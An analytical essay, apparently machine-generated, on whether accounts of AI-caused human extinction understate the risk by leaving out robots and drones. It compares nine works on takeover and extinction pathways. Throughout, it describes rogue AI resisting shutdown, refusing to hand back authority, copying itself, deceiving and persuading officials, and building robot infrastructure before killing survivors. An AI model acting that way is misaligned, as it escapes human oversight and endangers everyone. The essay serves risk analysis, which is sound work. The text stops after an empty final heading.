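# Does leaving out robots and drones make analyses of AI-caused human extinction understate the risk?

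## What counts as an extinction pathway, and where could robots enter one?

Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, while others find the idea far-fetched. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites a survey of 2,778 published AI researchers in which between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or an equally bad outcome.

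Written accounts of how AI could cause human extinction tend to focus on engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and the manipulation of people. Robots and drones seem to get much less attention. If so, these accounts may understate the risk, or the machines may add so little to it that omitting them makes no difference. To find out which, we need to define "extinction", "catastrophe" and "takeover", because people use these terms loosely and robots could matter a great deal for one of them and hardly at all for another.

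### Extinction, catastrophe and takeover

Extinction means the death of every human, or of so many that the species cannot recover. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, suggests that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. He also notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. That would be the worst event in human history, but it would leave perhaps a hundred times more survivors than the species needs to recover, assuming enough of them could find each other.

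Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a stricter definition, under which extinction has happened only when no living human remains. They treat a group of survivors too small to reproduce as a separate case, which requires an argument about biology and whatever technology the group still has. In practice, under either definition, anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what happens to the isolated survivors, the people who outlive a first disaster because they are remote, sheltered or in hiding.

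A global catastrophe is far easier to cause than extinction. There is no agreed threshold for one, but ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions two that are in use, 10 million deaths (or 10 trillion dollars of damage) and the loss of a tenth of the world's population. Ten million deaths is roughly one person in 800. So a convincing argument that AI might cause a catastrophe can still fall far short of showing that AI might cause extinction, which ÓhÉigeartaigh calls "a very high bar" even for several disasters combined.

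AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control that humans cannot reverse, whether or not anyone dies. Adam Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* uses the word slightly more narrowly, for cases in which AI systems actively seize power. Humans could also lose control without a seizure, through years of ordinary delegation to AI systems.

Suppose governments hand more and more of their work to AI systems, including tax, payments, communications and command of the armed forces. Officials later try to take back some of that authority, but the systems refuse, and nobody can force them because they control the money and the weapons. Meanwhile, farms keep producing food and hospitals stay open. The AI systems have taken over without killing anyone, and they might even have a practical reason to keep people alive if they still need electricians and truck drivers.

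Extinction can also happen without an AI takeover. A group of people might use AI to help make a pathogen, with the AI doing only what they ask.

The two events do influence each other. Bales points out that once AI systems with no concern for human welfare make the big decisions, humanity can no longer count on most decision-makers wanting the species to continue. Estimates of how much danger this adds are guesses. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI systems (systems that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions) would lead to literal extinction about 25% of the time and would kill about half of all living people on average. Most of his 25% comes from scenarios in which the AI systems expand industry so much and so fast that the Earth becomes unlivable. But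 he thinks that keeping humans alive through this would take well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach, so even a slight preference for human survival might be enough to prevent extinction.

Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative, and his figures count some drastic alterations of people without their consent as deaths. One commenter objects that the chance such systems would care even "a little bit" is no higher than 10–15%. Levin, another critic, expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, with little in between, partly because humans would fight back rather than let factories spread over them (*John Clark Levin's Shortform*). No one in this exchange treats takeover and extinction as the same thing.

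There may also be a long gap between losing control of AI and extinction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, who put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away and extinction ten to twenty years away. He named economic competition and "psychological parasitism" as causes of the loss of control, and neither requires robots.

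*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the same separation into a formula. Time starts at the moment of takeover. From then on humanity faces some danger of extinction at each instant, m(t), and the probability that humans are still around at time t is

M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds).

If the danger stayed at 1% a year, for instance, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century. If it fell quickly towards zero, humans could live on indefinitely under AI rule. The formula matters for robots because it can include machines built after the takeover. A commenter under *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that an AI with permanent control is in no hurry.

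### A pathway is a chain of steps

A pathway is a sequence of steps by which AI could bring about extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a typical one, in which an AI-driven process has serious real-world effects, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and then survival or recovery fails. Their main rule is that each link between steps needs its own evidence. For example, proof that a model can do brilliant biology doesn't establish whether anyone can stop an outbreak, and neither finding would establish what happens to a village on a remote island.

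Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, observes that arguments about AI takeover usually present catastrophe as the default result of building a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) and do not spell out the physical route. Chin then sketches one, borrowed from a work of fiction. The hazard is an AI with superintelligent capabilities, the event is that it creates bioweapons and builds drones, and the consequence is human extinction. The sketch is thin, but it identifies two physical tasks, making the pathogen and assembling the drones, that people or machines would have to do.

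Some pathways involve machines that their descriptions never mention. Greenblatt, for example, does not specify what does the digging and building in his industrial expansion pathway. But if humans are dying off while the factories multiply, machines are almost certainly doing that work.

### Existing technology only, digital channels only

Analysts describing extinction pathways usually want to avoid speculation, and one way to do that is to limit the tools the AI may use. Two such limits matter for robots and are easy to confuse.

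An existing-technology restriction limits a scenario to technology that is available when the analyst writes. It rules out swarms of microscopic self-copying machines, for example. It does not normally apply to the AI itself, which the analyst may imagine as much cleverer than any real system. An analysis that was right to leave out a robot in 2023, because it did not yet exist, may be out of date by 2026 if that robot is then on sale.

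The other limit confines the AI to digital channels, so it can act only through computers, by hacking, sending messages, making payments, or instructing people. It can still cause physical effects, but it needs people to do the physical part. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI with internet access can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer. One of its examples is a language model that, without trying to, caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

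A physical vector, as opposed to a digital channel, is a machine that an AI directs to act on the world, such as a drone, vehicle, robot arm or humanoid robot. A pathogen doesn't count because nobody steers it once it is loose.

Limiting a scenario to existing technology is different from limiting the AI to digital channels. Military drones already exist, so only the second limit excludes them. The first limit would exclude a method of persuasion far better than any now known, even if it were purely digital. An analyst who says "no science fiction" and then leaves out drones has therefore applied the second limit as well, perhaps without noticing. Some writers apply neither limit. Linch, in *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, expects that many future AI systems will control robots and other machines.

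An AI hacking the control system of an existing drone is hard to classify, because the break-in is digital but the drone is a physical vector. A scenario that covers only digital actions could include the hacking and still leave out what the drone does next.

### Robots, drones and the models that drive them

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves or handles things under the control of a program. A drone is a vehicle, usually an aircraft, with no person aboard. A human may steer it remotely, or software may do some or all of the steering. An AI can direct the drone without a human pilot only in the second case.

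Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe it as the overlap between classical robots and AI agents. Classical robots, such as the arms on a car assembly line, have little ability to reason or act on their own, while AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks, can reason but mostly have no bodies. Perlo and colleagues admit that the term is partly marketing and that the field grew out of decades of ordinary robotics.

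The software has changed with the arrival of robot foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that turn images and plain-language instructions into robot movements. The main kind, the vision-language-action model, takes in camera images and an instruction and repeatedly predicts the next fragment of movement, much as a chatbot predicts the next fragment of text. The appeal is that a single model might unpack groceries and then fold laundry, whereas an engineer programs a classical arm for one job.

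Perlo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI-controlled drones designed to kill were already in use, but that fully autonomous military robots were not yet common in combat.

### Three things a robot could do for a hostile AI

The most obvious role for robots is killing people directly. Films have made this role familiar, and it may be the one that serious authors are most embarrassed to discuss. In an extinction pathway, it may matter less at the start, when a pathogen could reach far more people, than in the aftermath. In an account of the RAND study, Vermeer identifies communities that isolate themselves during a pandemic as the main obstacle to extinction by disease. Robots that can travel would not need contagion to reach these communities.

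Robots could also do physical work, such as carrying goods, building things or doing laboratory tasks, none of which need look hostile. An AI limited to digital channels has to hire, deceive or coerce people for every such job, and each of those people might refuse, make mistakes or call the police. Robots would replace some of them. Whether that makes a large difference depends on how hard it is to get people to do the work, which may not be very hard when each person sees only a harmless piece of it.

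The last role is maintaining the AI's own infrastructure: power stations, cables, cooling, chips and the robots themselves. An article in the newsletter Understanding AI argued that few if any robots were agile enough for some of the jobs involved, such as fixing overhead power lines and underground fibre-optic cables, driving delivery trucks and replacing failing servers. One reader replied that this was about to change, and suggested banning such robots so that computers would still depend on people. Unless an AI is self-sufficient, meaning it can do all of this work without human labour, killing everyone would also kill the people who keep it running.

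Vermeer thinks that an AI would have to keep operating without human support to cause extinction, because killing everyone takes further action after society has begun to collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an AI need not stay active throughout a cascade of failures, since one action may set off consequences that continue by themselves. Both can be right about different pathways. The AI need not survive if the process it starts runs to extinction unaided, but the AI and its power supply must keep running if survivors have to be tracked down.

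These are roles, not types of machine. The same truck could deliver laboratory supplies one week and server parts the next. An analysis can include one role and omit another. Chin's summary includes drones but doesn't cover who would run the power grid afterwards. Vermeer's essay requires an AI that can outlast its human helpers, but it never mentions robots, either as killers or as repair crews. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, another LessWrong post, describes an AI that builds a large robotic infrastructure in one country and only then uses robotic swarms, together with biological and nuclear weapons, against the others. Saying that an author "ignores robots" is therefore usually too crude, because it doesn't identify which role is missing.

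Even a real gap might not matter. Sienicki and Sienicki supply a piece of notation that helps here. Let F be some hazardous AI-driven process and let Q be the probability that humanity avoids extinction if F happens. Then the probability of extinction by that route is

P(F) × (1 − Q).

As an invented example, if F has a 10% chance of happening and humanity has a 99.9% chance (Q) of avoiding extinction if it does, the extinction risk is 10% of 0.1%, or 0.01%. If robots that do physical work raise the chance of F to 15%, the risk rises by half. If robots that can reach survivors, and keep the AI running while they do it, instead lower Q to 99%, the risk rises tenfold, even though Q has fallen by less than one percentage point. A small change in Q can therefore affect the risk much more than a large change in the chance of F. But if people would have done the same work anyway, or if the robots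 break down within a month for lack of spare parts, neither number changes much, and leaving robots out has little effect on the estimate.

We first need to know whether analyses of AI-caused extinction leave out attack, physical work or upkeep by machines. Even if they do, we still need to know whether including the missing role changes the conclusion.

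## Do analyses of AI extinction really leave robots out?

A rough way to check whether analyses of AI extinction leave robots out is to look for robots in some prominent ones. The nine works in the table below are a deliberate selection, not a random sample. Five looked likely to leave robots out, three looked likely to feature them, and one is a recent general survey of pathways. The totals therefore can't be generalized to the whole literature, but the works do show whether the omission happens and what form it takes.

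For each work, the table records whether machines attack people, do physical work, or keep the AI's own infrastructure running. "Mentioned" means a machine appears in that role. "Analysed" means the author also discusses whether machines could fill it, or what would go wrong if they couldn't. Choosing between the two labels takes judgement, and a few entries could reasonably go the other way.

### Where robots are missing

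The clearest example of leaving robots out is Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a September 2026 explainer for general readers. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had just said publicly that AI might kill off humanity within a decade, and Axios described how that could happen. People might use AI to create biological, chemical or other weapons. Or a rogue AI might develop such weapons for others, cripple infrastructure with a massive cyberattack, or centralise power in a way that brings down civilisation. The explainer never mentions robots or drones. It describes the rogue AI copying itself and resisting shutdown, but doesn't address who would keep the AI's electricity on after it had crippled the infrastructure.

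Axios was writing a short news explainer and passing on what experts "generally worry about". Lack of space is a weaker excuse for a long document by specialists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises the science for governments, with guidance from more than 100 experts. It does discuss robots. It classes the models that control them as a type of general-purpose AI, and it lists useful robot work, such as household chores, among the things most experts agree current systems cannot do.

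But Bengio and colleagues don't mention robots in their section on loss of control, where they describe human extinction as the worst outcome that some experts consider plausible. They list seven capabilities that could help an AI escape control, including deception, persuasion and evading oversight, and an AI could use all of them from a computer. Their examples of channels an AI might use to affect the world are internet connections, cloud computing, social media, chatbots and software tools. They do discuss persistence, the ability to keep running despite attempts at shutdown, but they mean copying the model to new hardware and fending off people who try to stop it, and they don't discuss who would repair that hardware.

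The section is mainly about losing control, which doesn't require robots, and Bengio and colleagues name the lack of detailed threat modelling as a gap in the evidence. But the section doesn't describe any physical steps by which loss of control might lead to extinction.

Sienicki and Sienicki discuss eight broad pathways to catastrophe: dependence on critical infrastructure, cyber instability, military escalation, biological and chemical misuse, economic disruption, political destabilisation, concentration of power, and combinations of the others. Robots are not one of these pathways and have no part in any of them. Under military escalation, for instance, they worry that AI leaves people less time to check information and make decisions, but they don't mention the machines that would do the fighting.

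The same chapter comes close to discussing robots' role in physical work when it turns to biology. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that doing well on a test of knowledge doesn't establish that anyone could carry out the work in a laboratory. A robot might matter here because it could do work that a person lacks the skill or willingness to do, but they don't take the point further. They don't claim that their list of pathways is complete, though, and elsewhere in the paper they take up the objection that "AI Has No Body", so the omission applies only to the list.

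### Three authors who do think about machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky probably has the strongest reputation of any author for ignoring ordinary robots, because of a scenario in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 essay on the site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. In the scenario, an AI with internet access gets an unwitting person to do a small piece of laboratory work. That work starts a line of microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky calls this his "lower-bound" model, meaning that a sufficiently powerful intelligence could do at least this much and might well find a better method.

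Yudkowsky's scenario has no drones or humanoids. Microscopic machines that run on sunlight do all the physical work, including the building and the killing. His general claim is that a sufficiently intelligent system could become overpowering without relying on human infrastructure. He recognizes that an AI needs some way to act in the physical world, and he relies on a technology that nobody has built to provide it. Whether that counts as leaving robots out depends on whether a self-copying machine too small to see is a robot. For anyone who doubts that such machines are possible, the scenario doesn't explain how an AI would do the physical work.

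In the essay's most famous line, Yudkowsky compares losing a conflict with such an AI to everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replied that if this happened in something like today's society, the AI would probably doom itself too. That is a good objection if the AI depends on power stations staffed by people. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's full scenario, in which the tiny machines are supposed to make human infrastructure unnecessary, but that scenario then depends on those machines.

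Holden Karnofsky wanted an argument that didn't need them. His essay of the same year in Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, assumes AI systems with roughly human abilities and relies on there being many of them. Using another researcher's estimates of computing costs, he calculates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money and rent more computers.

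Karnofsky does consider robots. He expects that AI systems may come to operate cars, robots, military drones and aircraft as an ordinary part of the economy. He also imagines them securing a "headquarters", protected property where they can run servers and set up manufacturing robots to build military equipment. But he adds that wide use of robots and drones "isn't strictly necessary" for the situation to be risky, because AI systems could recruit human allies. To explain how an AI without a body could be dangerous, he describes a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and therefore about disembodied AI.

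Cold Takes doesn't cover how AI systems would maintain the equipment they depend on. Karnofsky spends a long appendix on how they could avoid being switched off, for example by hiding on a company's servers or having human allies buy property for them, but that is a different problem from replacing a worn-out transformer when no people are left. The omission may matter little for his own argument, because he defines defeat as humanity being "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", and in two of those outcomes people survive who could be made to do repairs. Anyone who uses his argument to show that AI could cause extinction has to explain how repairs would get done without people.

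Noah Smith, who writes about economics, includes robots in his 2026 Noahpinion essay, *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, but they worry him least. He ranks three ways AI might destroy humanity by how hard they would be. An army of robots hunting people down would be "fairly hard". Starving people by disabling the software in farm machinery would be easier, although he thinks people could probably get a different AI to repair it. He believes killing people with engineered viruses would be easier still, and this threat worries him most.

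Smith's reasons for ranking robots last concern how an AI would sustain itself as much as how it would attack. He argues that an AI couldn't safely do without people until it controlled its entire supply chain, including mining, chip-making, data centres and robot manufacturing. He calls robotics "still fairly rudimentary" and expects AI to need humans to act for it in the physical world for years. He also suspects that an AI capable of running the whole chain would be wise enough to prefer peaceful coexistence.

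Smith ranks the virus scenario first and robots last, but his virus scenario also depends on robots. A human terrorist directs the AI, and laboratories that are already robotic produce the viruses. Smith supports this by pointing to the growing automation of real laboratories. By "robots" he evidently means an army. He treats the army and the virus as alternatives, though one could follow the other. He also says the viruses would quite possibly lead to extinction, but doesn't explain what would happen to people they never reach.

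### Stories in which robots have a main part

Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone. They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and they sort every possible case by who intended it. The categories, in order, are omnicide that nobody intended, and omnicide intended by a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or an AI. A case that fits several categories goes into the earliest one. The categories cover every case by construction and don't depend on which machines or weapons are involved.

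Each category comes with a story, and robots or drones appear in four of the five, all except the one about individuals. In the unintentional one, humanoid robots become helpers, then workers, then legal persons who outnumber human voters. The economy comes to serve machines, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people starve. Robots kill the few who resist by force. In the story about states, countries hand their defence to fleets of tens of millions of drones with fixed rules for retaliation, and a border incident grows into a war that their leaders cannot stop. In the story about companies, robotics firms with self-sustaining factories fight their own governments, and one firm secretly uses its robots to make a pathogen.

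The story in which an AI intends to kill is the most interesting one on the question of upkeep. At first, a social taboo stops the most capable AI systems from operating robots in public, so they employ people to carry out their instructions. Many of these workers realise that a robot could do their job if it were legal, which means the need for human hands is legal rather than technical. One AI then reasons that it would lose its electricity supply if a disaster wiped out humans. The AI systems that eventually take over build a large fleet of robots to run an economy without people, and only then kill the remaining humans.

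These are stories, and they assume claims that a sceptic would want to see argued for. Critch and Tsimerman make humanoid robots commonplace from 2027, now only weeks away, and explain this in half a sentence as a result of AI-assisted research. The stories are enough to show that robots fit naturally into many kinds of extinction scenario, but they are not evidence that the robots would work.

The bad ending of AI 2027, a detailed forecast written as a story and published in 2025 by a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, explains more fully how the machines would come to exist. In 2028 a superintelligent AI persuades governments to set up special economic zones where it acts as central planner. People build the first factories, following the AI's instructions, delivered through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of that year the zones produce a million robots a month, and most of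 the new production capacity is used to expand production further.

The scenario estimates that an economy of this kind, left to itself, could double in about a year, compared with about twenty years for today's world economy. It supports this with loose comparisons. A car factory today needs less than a year to make cars that together weigh about as much as the factory, and plants and insects can double in weeks. The scenario also says that all of this is hard to predict.

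In AI 2027, the killing comes in 2030, when the AI finds the remaining humans an obstacle to its expansion and releases biological weapons that kill most of them within hours. Drones kill the few who are left, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines. Robots have all three roles in the story, but they do physical work and take over upkeep for about two years before any drone attacks a survivor. The loss of control comes earlier still and doesn't require robots. By the story's account, humans lose their last plausible chance of control around the end of 2027, when the AI is mostly doing corporate politics and lobbying.

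In a shorter summary of AI 2027 on the same site, the AI releases a bioweapon "once a sufficient number of robots have been built", and the bioweapon kills all humans. The summary includes the robots that make human workers unnecessary but omits the drones that kill the survivors. In the full text, those drones turn an enormous catastrophe into extinction, so anyone who knew the scenario only from the summary would think that the bioweapon alone killed everyone. The same could happen to other scenarios as people retell them.

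In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin argues that an AI that wants to kill everyone and then rule the planet must have robotic infrastructure that runs without people. He deliberately leaves out superintelligence and Yudkowsky's microscopic machines because many readers find them improbable, so ordinary robots have to do the jobs the microscopic ones would have done. He names chip manufacturing as the main difficulty and guesses that building up the infrastructure might take around a year.

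| Work | Attacking people | Physical work | Upkeep | Limits the authors set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI (Yudkowsky's 2022 scenario) | Microscopic machines instead | Microscopic machines, after one human helper | Microscopic machines instead | None; assumes technology nobody has built |
| Cold Takes (2022) | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | AI of roughly human ability |
| Critch and Tsimerman (2025) | Mentioned | Mentioned | Analysed | Killing only, so no extinction through falling birth rates |
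| AI 2027 (2025) | Mentioned | Analysed | Analysed | None |
| *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* | Mentioned | Analysed | Analysed | No superintelligence, no microscopic machines |
| Bengio and colleagues (2026), section on loss of control | Absent | Absent | Absent | Evidence published before December 2025 |
| Noahpinion (2026) | Analysed | Analysed, as laboratory automation | Analysed | None |
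| Axios (September 2026) | Absent | Absent | Absent | None |
| Sienicki and Sienicki (October 2026), list of pathways | Absent | Absent | Absent | No detail on how to cause harm |

Four of the nine works leave out upkeep, while three leave out attack and three leave out physical work. The sample was hand-picked, so a difference of one could easily be chance. How authors treat the roles they include is more informative. Every author who includes upkeep by ordinary robots also reasons about it, presumably because it's hard to think of an AI running its own power supply without wondering how. In contrast, machines attack people in five of the works, but only Smith discusses whether they could do it, and only in a few sentences.

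None of the nine works is explicitly limited to existing technology. Bengio and colleagues come closest, but their cut-off date applies to the evidence they review and doesn't stop them from discussing future systems. A rule against speculative technology therefore can't explain why robots are left out of works in this sample. Yudkowsky's work has the most speculative technology but no ordinary robots, while Turchin's, which has the strictest limits on speculation, includes many.

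### A gap in the research

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, thinks there is a gap and has offered to pay people to fill it. Its note on robotics is part of "Blind Spots", a series on areas of AI safety that it considers neglected. The funder accepts that good technical work on robots' abilities, training data and hardware exists and is growing, but it finds that analysis of what this work means for catastrophic risk, AI self-sufficiency or competition between countries is "almost entirely absent". This complaint is narrower than the claim that extinction scenarios leave robots out.

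The funder cares about robots mainly because the need for human cooperation currently limits the harm an AI can do. Most ways for an AI to do physical harm depend on people, and the most dangerous actions need several people to agree. Dexterous robots with a good power supply would remove that limit. The note describes an autonomous army that can reach remote islands and maintain itself without human help. But the funder also believes that much less than an army could be catastrophic, such as a system able to run biology laboratories by itself.

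Coefficient Giving also cites the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who argues that no AI takeover can last unless the AI is self-sufficient. If she is right, progress in robotics is one of the better indicators of how close a lasting takeover might be. Robotics also matters economically, because it could lead to what Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call an "industrial explosion", in which robots and automated factories build more of themselves and human labour no longer limits growth. Rival states would have strong military motives to push for it.

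The last reason is that robots could improve quickly. The research group Epoch AI found that the largest models for robotic manipulation (handling objects) train on roughly 1% of the computing power used for leading AI models in other fields, so computing power isn't what limits them. They seem to lack data, and this shortage could ease quickly as companies put more robots to work and improve their simulations. An analyst who decided a few years ago that robots could safely be ignored might need to reconsider.

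A funder asking for grant applications has some incentive to call a subject neglected, and the note doesn't survey the literature to support "almost entirely absent". Its own citations of Cotra and of Davidson and Hadshar show that some people have connected robots with takeover and rapid growth. Still, the nine works mostly support the funder's claim, because several include robots in their scenarios but hardly any give evidence about robots. Critch and Tsimerman's stories give robots whatever abilities the plot needs. AI 2027 bases its growth estimates on car factories, wartime production and biology, not on measurements of what robots can do. Smith calls robotics rudimentary without giving a figure.

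Robots can fairly be called a "recurring omission" in the sample's brief overviews and lists of hazards, but not in its worked-out scenarios. The overviews and lists sort dangers by type, such as biological or cyber, and robots aren't a type in that sense because they could play a part in any of them. Nearly all the scenarios that follow events through to the last deaths use machines of some kind, and AI 2027, one of the most detailed, cannot reach extinction without them. However, AI 2027 describes the growth of the robot economy for pages and covers how the drones find a submarine in a single clause.

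## Why do authors leave robots out, and are the reasons good?

Few authors who leave robots out explain why, but other writers have defended doing so. Some argue that the case for danger doesn't need robots, and others that robots make the case sound silly. Other reasons are that robotics lags behind other kinds of AI, that autonomous weapons already have their own experts, and that some researchers think it's a mistake to list an AI's possible methods. Each of these reasons has some merit, but a reason can justify leaving robots out of an argument that AI is dangerous without justifying leaving them out of an estimate of the risk.

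### The argument from weaker assumptions

Leaving robots out of an argument gives sceptics one less assumption to reject. For this reason, Karnofsky didn't want his case in Cold Takes to depend on robots or superintelligence. He argued that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity through sheer numbers. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, an older explainer from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks, goes further and argues that a misaligned superintelligence would need only an internet connection to cause trouble. "Even if building robots were physically impossible", it argues, such an AI could pay people to do its work or manipulate them into it.

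Karnofsky considers the objection that AIs can't be dangerous without bodies. His short answer is that they could recruit human allies, make money, and "tele-operate robots and other military equipment". Part of this answer depends on robots. Without them, his argument rests on the allies and the money. He expects robots to be around, but he doesn't want anyone to reject his conclusion because they doubt that forecast.

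This is sound reasoning if the aim is to show that a danger exists. To see what it leaves open, we can split extinction caused by AI into two kinds:

P(extinction) = P(D) + P(R)

Here D is extinction by a route that would have worked without robots, and R is extinction by a route that would have failed without them. Karnofsky's argument concerns only D. If he is right, the total risk is at least P(D), because R can only add to it.

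As an invented example, suppose P(D) is 1%. If P(R) is 0.01%, leaving robots out hardly changes the total. If P(R) is 5%, it omits five-sixths of the risk. The argument for D is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to work out which case we are in.

It's easy to mistake the minimum for the estimate. Doubting that an AI could hire or trick enough people is only a reason to lower P(D), but a sceptic might conclude from it that extinction by AI is far-fetched. The Future of Life Institute's explainer makes such mistakes easier, because it goes from the claim that a dangerous AI doesn't need robots to the claim that robots aren't the main concern. The second claim doesn't follow, because robots could make an AI more dangerous even if it doesn't need them.

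How much the omission matters depends on how likely extinction already seems without robots. If someone thinks a superintelligence would almost certainly succeed without them, including robots can raise their estimate only slightly. Leaving robots out is therefore most likely to distort the estimates of people who think extinction is hard to cause, such as those who think pathogens and nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors.

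Leaving out robots can also make the risk look too large. A route belongs in D only if it works without robots. If an AI needs machines to reach isolated survivors, or to keep its own electricity on until everyone is dead, then a scenario without those machines leaves out a necessary step rather than making a weaker assumption.

### The Terminator problem

The Future of Life Institute's explainer says that many AI researchers roll their eyes at headlines such as "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind". The Institute thinks such articles, usually illustrated with an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon, combine up to three misconceptions: that the danger lies in machines becoming conscious, in machines becoming evil, or in robots. It also sympathises with Rodney Brooks and other robotics pioneers, who feel that tabloids have demonised them.

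Writers do face this kind of ridicule. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* brings up the Terminator films and *2001: A Space Odyssey* to dismiss fears of an AI takeover. It argues that such scenarios "reflect a misunderstanding of AI" and distract from more mundane and far more likely risks. An author who expects that response has a good reason to keep armed robots out of the text, and especially out of the illustrations.

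But a scenario's resemblance to a film isn't evidence about whether it will happen, and authors are inconsistent about leaving such scenarios out. In Scientific American's summary of *The Terminator*, a computer defence system becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war that wipes out much of humanity. The film's robots hunt the survivors. Analysts still list nuclear war as a danger, but they leave out the robots. That may be a mistake when the question is extinction, which requires that no one survives.

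The institute itself doesn't treat all robots as a myth. Its page *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes the two scenarios it says experts consider most likely, starting with autonomous weapons. It warns that these weapons could cause mass casualties in the wrong hands, and that humans could plausibly lose control of them in a war because they would be designed to be hard to switch off. The same page later repeats the passage that calls robots a misconception. The two passages can be reconciled, since a weapon that works as designed is different from a robot that becomes conscious and hates us. But a hurried reader could easily conclude that no sensible person worries about killer machines.

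In a late 2025 online discussion about explaining the danger to ordinary people, one writer set out rules for an extinction story that would pass a "mom test", meaning that the writer's own mother would believe it. The rules excluded robots, bioweapons and boiling oceans because the writer thought conventional methods were more believable. The writer accepted stories in which an AI uses robots after humans are extinct, but not stories in which "war-bots or drones" hunt people down.

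The writer soon broke the rule against robots. Another participant suggested an AI that settles on Mars and bombards the Earth with meteorites. The writer thought this far too exotic and found it more believable that China would start building war robots and an AI would take control of them all. The writer then admitted that the ban was "my weakest rule".

Another participant thought it was a mistake to leave out bioweapons or drones for the sake of believability, and reported that British civil servants, most of them not technical people, had taken the threat seriously in 2023. This suggests that whether drones sound silly depends on the audience, though it's a single anecdote and doesn't separate drones from pathogens.

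The writer agreed that these threats were convincing on their merits, but thought that mentioning bioweapons to someone new to the subject would mean "two things she doesn't understand" instead of one. The rules were therefore meant to keep the argument easy for newcomers to follow, not to identify what is likely to happen. An analyst who applied them consistently to an estimate of risk would have to exclude engineered pathogens, the method that many extinction scenarios rely on most.

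### Robots as a later problem

The best reason for giving robots less attention may be that AI will be able to use other methods sooner. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from mid-2026, accepts that today's leading AI systems would "certainly find it easier" to get humans to act in the physical world than to act through a robot. The institute exists to get more people working on robot safety, so it had no obvious motive to concede this. If an AI could use people to carry out a catastrophic attack years before it could use robots, it makes sense to work first on preventing attacks that use people. Smith's low ranking of the robot army rests partly on the same view of robotics.

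A stronger version of the timing argument is that robots don't need separate attention, because superintelligent language models will come first and then "solve" robotics. On this view, the important event is the arrival of superintelligence. Even Vinje, who complains on LessWrong that safety researchers neglect robotics, thinks there may be a short path from sufficiently advanced AI to capable robots.

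Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research laboratory for robot safety, disagree. They argue that robotics is many problems rather than one that is either solved or unsolved, because different physical actions need different abilities. They expect AI models to pick up these abilities as people deploy and train them in more and more real settings. The Physical AI Safety Institute thinks robots that handle objects reliably could even arrive before AI can advance robotics research by itself. Both groups want support for work on robots, so they have an interest in robots mattering soon. Neither offers much evidence about the order of events, which is hard to forecast.

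Even if capable robots do come last, as in the timing argument, they could still account for a large part of the risk. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction before such robots exist and, if it doesn't, a 10% chance of causing it later because robots make it possible. The later danger adds 9 percentage points, because there is a 90% chance that humanity survives to face it. The total is 19%, so someone who stopped counting when the robots arrived would report about half of the risk. An analyst can ignore the later danger only if they think the earlier one is almost certain to kill everyone.

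Timing is a reason to work on some problems before others, and to leave robots out of a forecast for the next year or two, but it's a poor reason to leave them out of a forecast for the century. The claim that robots aren't good enough yet will eventually stop being true, and authors who rely on it seldom say when they expect that to happen.

The timing argument treats robots as one weapon among several and assumes an AI would use whichever is ready first. But if an AI needed robots to replace the people who maintain its power supply and computers, it would have a reason to wait for the robots before killing anyone. Slow progress in robotics would then delay extinction by every method, including pathogens, and the state of robotics would be among the most important things to know about timing.

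### Someone else's subject

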